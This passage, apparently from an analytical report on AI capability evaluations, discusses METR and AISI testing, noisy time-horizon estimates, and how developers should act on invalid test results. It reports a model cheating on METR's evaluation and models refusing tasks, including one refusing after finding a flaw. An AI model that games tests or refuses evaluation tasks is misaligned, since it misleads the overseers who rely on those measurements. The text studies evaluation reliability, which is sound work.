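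US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) had similar problems when they tested an early version of o1 before its release. The model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes tried the evaluations on a small set of development tasks, fixed the problems they found and ran the full set. Some problems remained, so they made more fixes using the development tasks and ran the full set again.

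They then published scores. On the 40 Cybench challenges, o1 solved 45% at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. But they make no claims about other versions of o1, and warn that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. They also caution against taking the results as a sign that the model is safe to release. The error bars cover variation between tasks but not the effect of a different agent design, which was the main source of doubt about this model.

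A good report would include both a statement like METR's and the kind of detail the institutes give. METR's statement is more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, because it identifies the conclusion that the evidence can't support. The institutes give more detail about what they did, so other evaluators can judge how thorough the repairs were.

#### The 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026, METR issued a warning about time horizons above 16 hours. The warning is about the measuring instrument, so it applies to every model that scores above that threshold. This is fairer than deciding case by case, when evaluators might be tempted to question only the results that surprise them.

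Understanding AI reports that METR's earlier interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Even that interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in those times makes the intervals 14% wider. If the estimated times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

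An estimate above 16 hours still shows that a model is capable, since a model can only get one by doing well on most of the suite. But the estimate is beyond the range the suite can measure, so it can't show that the model is limited enough to be safe.

METR publishes a time horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it "can stand behind", and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. It says that it has limited capacity and that readers shouldn't treat its page as a complete record. This policy keeps unreliable estimates off the page, but readers can't tell whether METR never started measuring a missing model, was still working on it, or tried and failed. Medical researchers deal with the same problem by registering trials before they begin. A public list of the evaluations METR had started, with the outcome of each, would show readers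 which ones had produced no result.

#### Harder questions in November 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026, on research skills that are getting harder to measure, added longer tasks. It also added tasks that require judgement, which no simple program can grade.

In one case, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The comparison with people makes the second result easier to interpret, because it shows that the task was possible. The first result would need a similar control. If the staff also scored evaluations written by people, without knowing who had written them, and found some of those useful, the models' failure would be good evidence of a weakness in the models. If the staff rejected nearly all of those too, the result would mostly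 show that their standard is very strict.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts of how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content, because it had changed its simulation method so much that the forecasts were no longer comparable with the rates in real use. OpenAI instead tested the new method on GPT-5.5 and found that the simulated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. This is some evidence that the new method works, but the accuracy of the old forecasts remains unknown, and OpenAI was right not to present the new result as a check on them.

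### What to do after a no-measurement result

A decision-maker who receives a no-measurement result can repeat the test, turn to other evidence or act as if the danger might be real. A simple calculation helps to choose. Let *p* be the probability that the model has a dangerous capability, *H* the expected harm from releasing such a model without extra safeguards, and *D* the cost of the safeguards or of a delay. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth their cost when

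*p* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose *p* is 5%, *H* is 100 and *D* is 3. The expected harm is 5, so the safeguards are worthwhile. Now suppose a sound test finds nothing, a result ten times as likely if the capability is absent as if it is present. Then *p* falls to about 0.5% and the expected harm to 0.5, so the developer can reasonably do without the safeguards.

If the test was broken, *p* stays at 5%, and the right decision is the one the developer would have made without the test. But *p* should rise if the way the test failed is a warning, as when the new model refused only after it had found the flaw.

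#### Repeating the test

Repeating the test is usually best when someone can repair the fault and there is time. As a guide to the time needed, METR reports that its own evaluations take at least one to two weeks. It runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. These would theoretically take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and several people review the suspicious runs.

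In the imaginary evaluation, the evaluators wouldn't need to repeat every run. They could repair the connection and give the refused tasks to a helpful-only version of the model, after checking that it is as skilled as the released version. If no more than 20 of the 36 missing runs succeeded, the overall success rate would be 25% or lower, before allowing for chance.

Evaluators must fix the number of repeats in advance. Suppose a model is above the threshold, but a noisy evaluation has a 20% chance of placing it below. A developer who can run the evaluation up to three times, stopping at the first reassuring result, has a 49% chance of getting one. Evaluators should also report every attempt, including the ones they discarded.

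#### Using other evidence

METR chose this option after cheating invalidated its time-horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol. It relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

When a test is spoiled, a conclusion based on other evidence is sound if that evidence doesn't share the test's fault and would have looked different had the model been dangerous. The direction of any shared error also matters. If the model cheated on OpenAI's benchmarks too, its scores were too high, so a finding that it fell short of the threshold is more reliable. Refusals or broken tools would have made the scores too low and the finding less reliable.

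The model's distance from the threshold helps METR's case. OpenAI's system card places GPT-5.6 Sol below "High" in self-improvement, a less demanding level than "Critical". A model that could fully automate AI research would probably have stood out on many benchmarks, so moderately unreliable evidence is enough to rule that out. The same evidence would be too weak to show that a model was just below "High". The evidence also comes largely from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

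METR described this kind of reasoning more fully in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Agents had so far improved fairly smoothly, and they rarely did as well in real use as on benchmarks. METR therefore treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper limits on what the model could do in practice, and compared them with the skills a dangerous model would need. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that the company had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information. Because METR stated these assumptions, readers can see what would undermine its conclusion. For instance, a benchmark estimate would not be an upper limit if the model had refused half the tasks.

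Readers can check such a conclusion only if they can see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on internal information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on that material, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. As STREAM suggests for sensitive material, a second independent body could examine the evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

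#### Treating the danger as not ruled out

When the test can't be repeated in time and the other evidence is weak, the developer can apply the safeguards that the dangerous capability would require. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed stricter protections, it released the model with them, without announcing that the model was dangerous. The same distinction between taking a precaution and reporting a finding applies to tests of a model's tendencies, such as those from which Apollo declined to draw a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

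### Is caution the right default?

The main argument for caution is that if a no-measurement result lets a release go ahead, the developer gains from a broken test. Even without sabotage, a busy team could leave a faulty tool unrepaired because its failures look like safety. If the same result triggers extra safeguards, the team has a reason to fix the tool.

Caution also has drawbacks. Evaluators often have only brief access to a model, and new models tend to expose new faults in old tests, so no-measurement results will be common. Delays keep useful products from people, including defensive tools in fields such as computer security. Safeguards that block harmful requests also block some legitimate ones. If every broken terminal leads to emergency measures, people may stop taking those measures seriously.

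A cautious default can also bias the validity verdict that triggers it. When reporting an invalid test means weeks of delay, developers have a reason to call the test valid. They might lower the minimum coverage, count refusals as failures or describe a broken tool as part of the challenge. The published score would then look more reliable than before, and readers would be worse off than if the developers had admitted that the test was invalid.

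This is a strong objection to letting developers judge whether their own tests are valid, but it doesn't show that a failed test should count as a pass. R-BED requires that, where severe harm is possible, the person who approves a release is neither the owner of the evaluation nor the owner of the business. Evaluators can go further by having people outside the company set a minimum coverage before the test and use it to decide whether the test was valid. Publishing the full table makes it easier to notice an unannounced change to the rule.

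The default can also be less burdensome than failing the test. A developer could release the model to a small group, with controls that block the dangerous use, while it spends a few weeks repairing and repeating the evaluation. The restrictions would end if a valid test gave a reassuring result, and would stay if the developer never ran one. Where the possible harm is modest and easy to reverse, the calculation with *p*, *H* and *D* may favour an ordinary release even after a failed test. Srivastava leaves open whether R-BED's rules would stop the decisions that experts consider unsupported without also stopping many that they consider sound, and proposes a study to find out.
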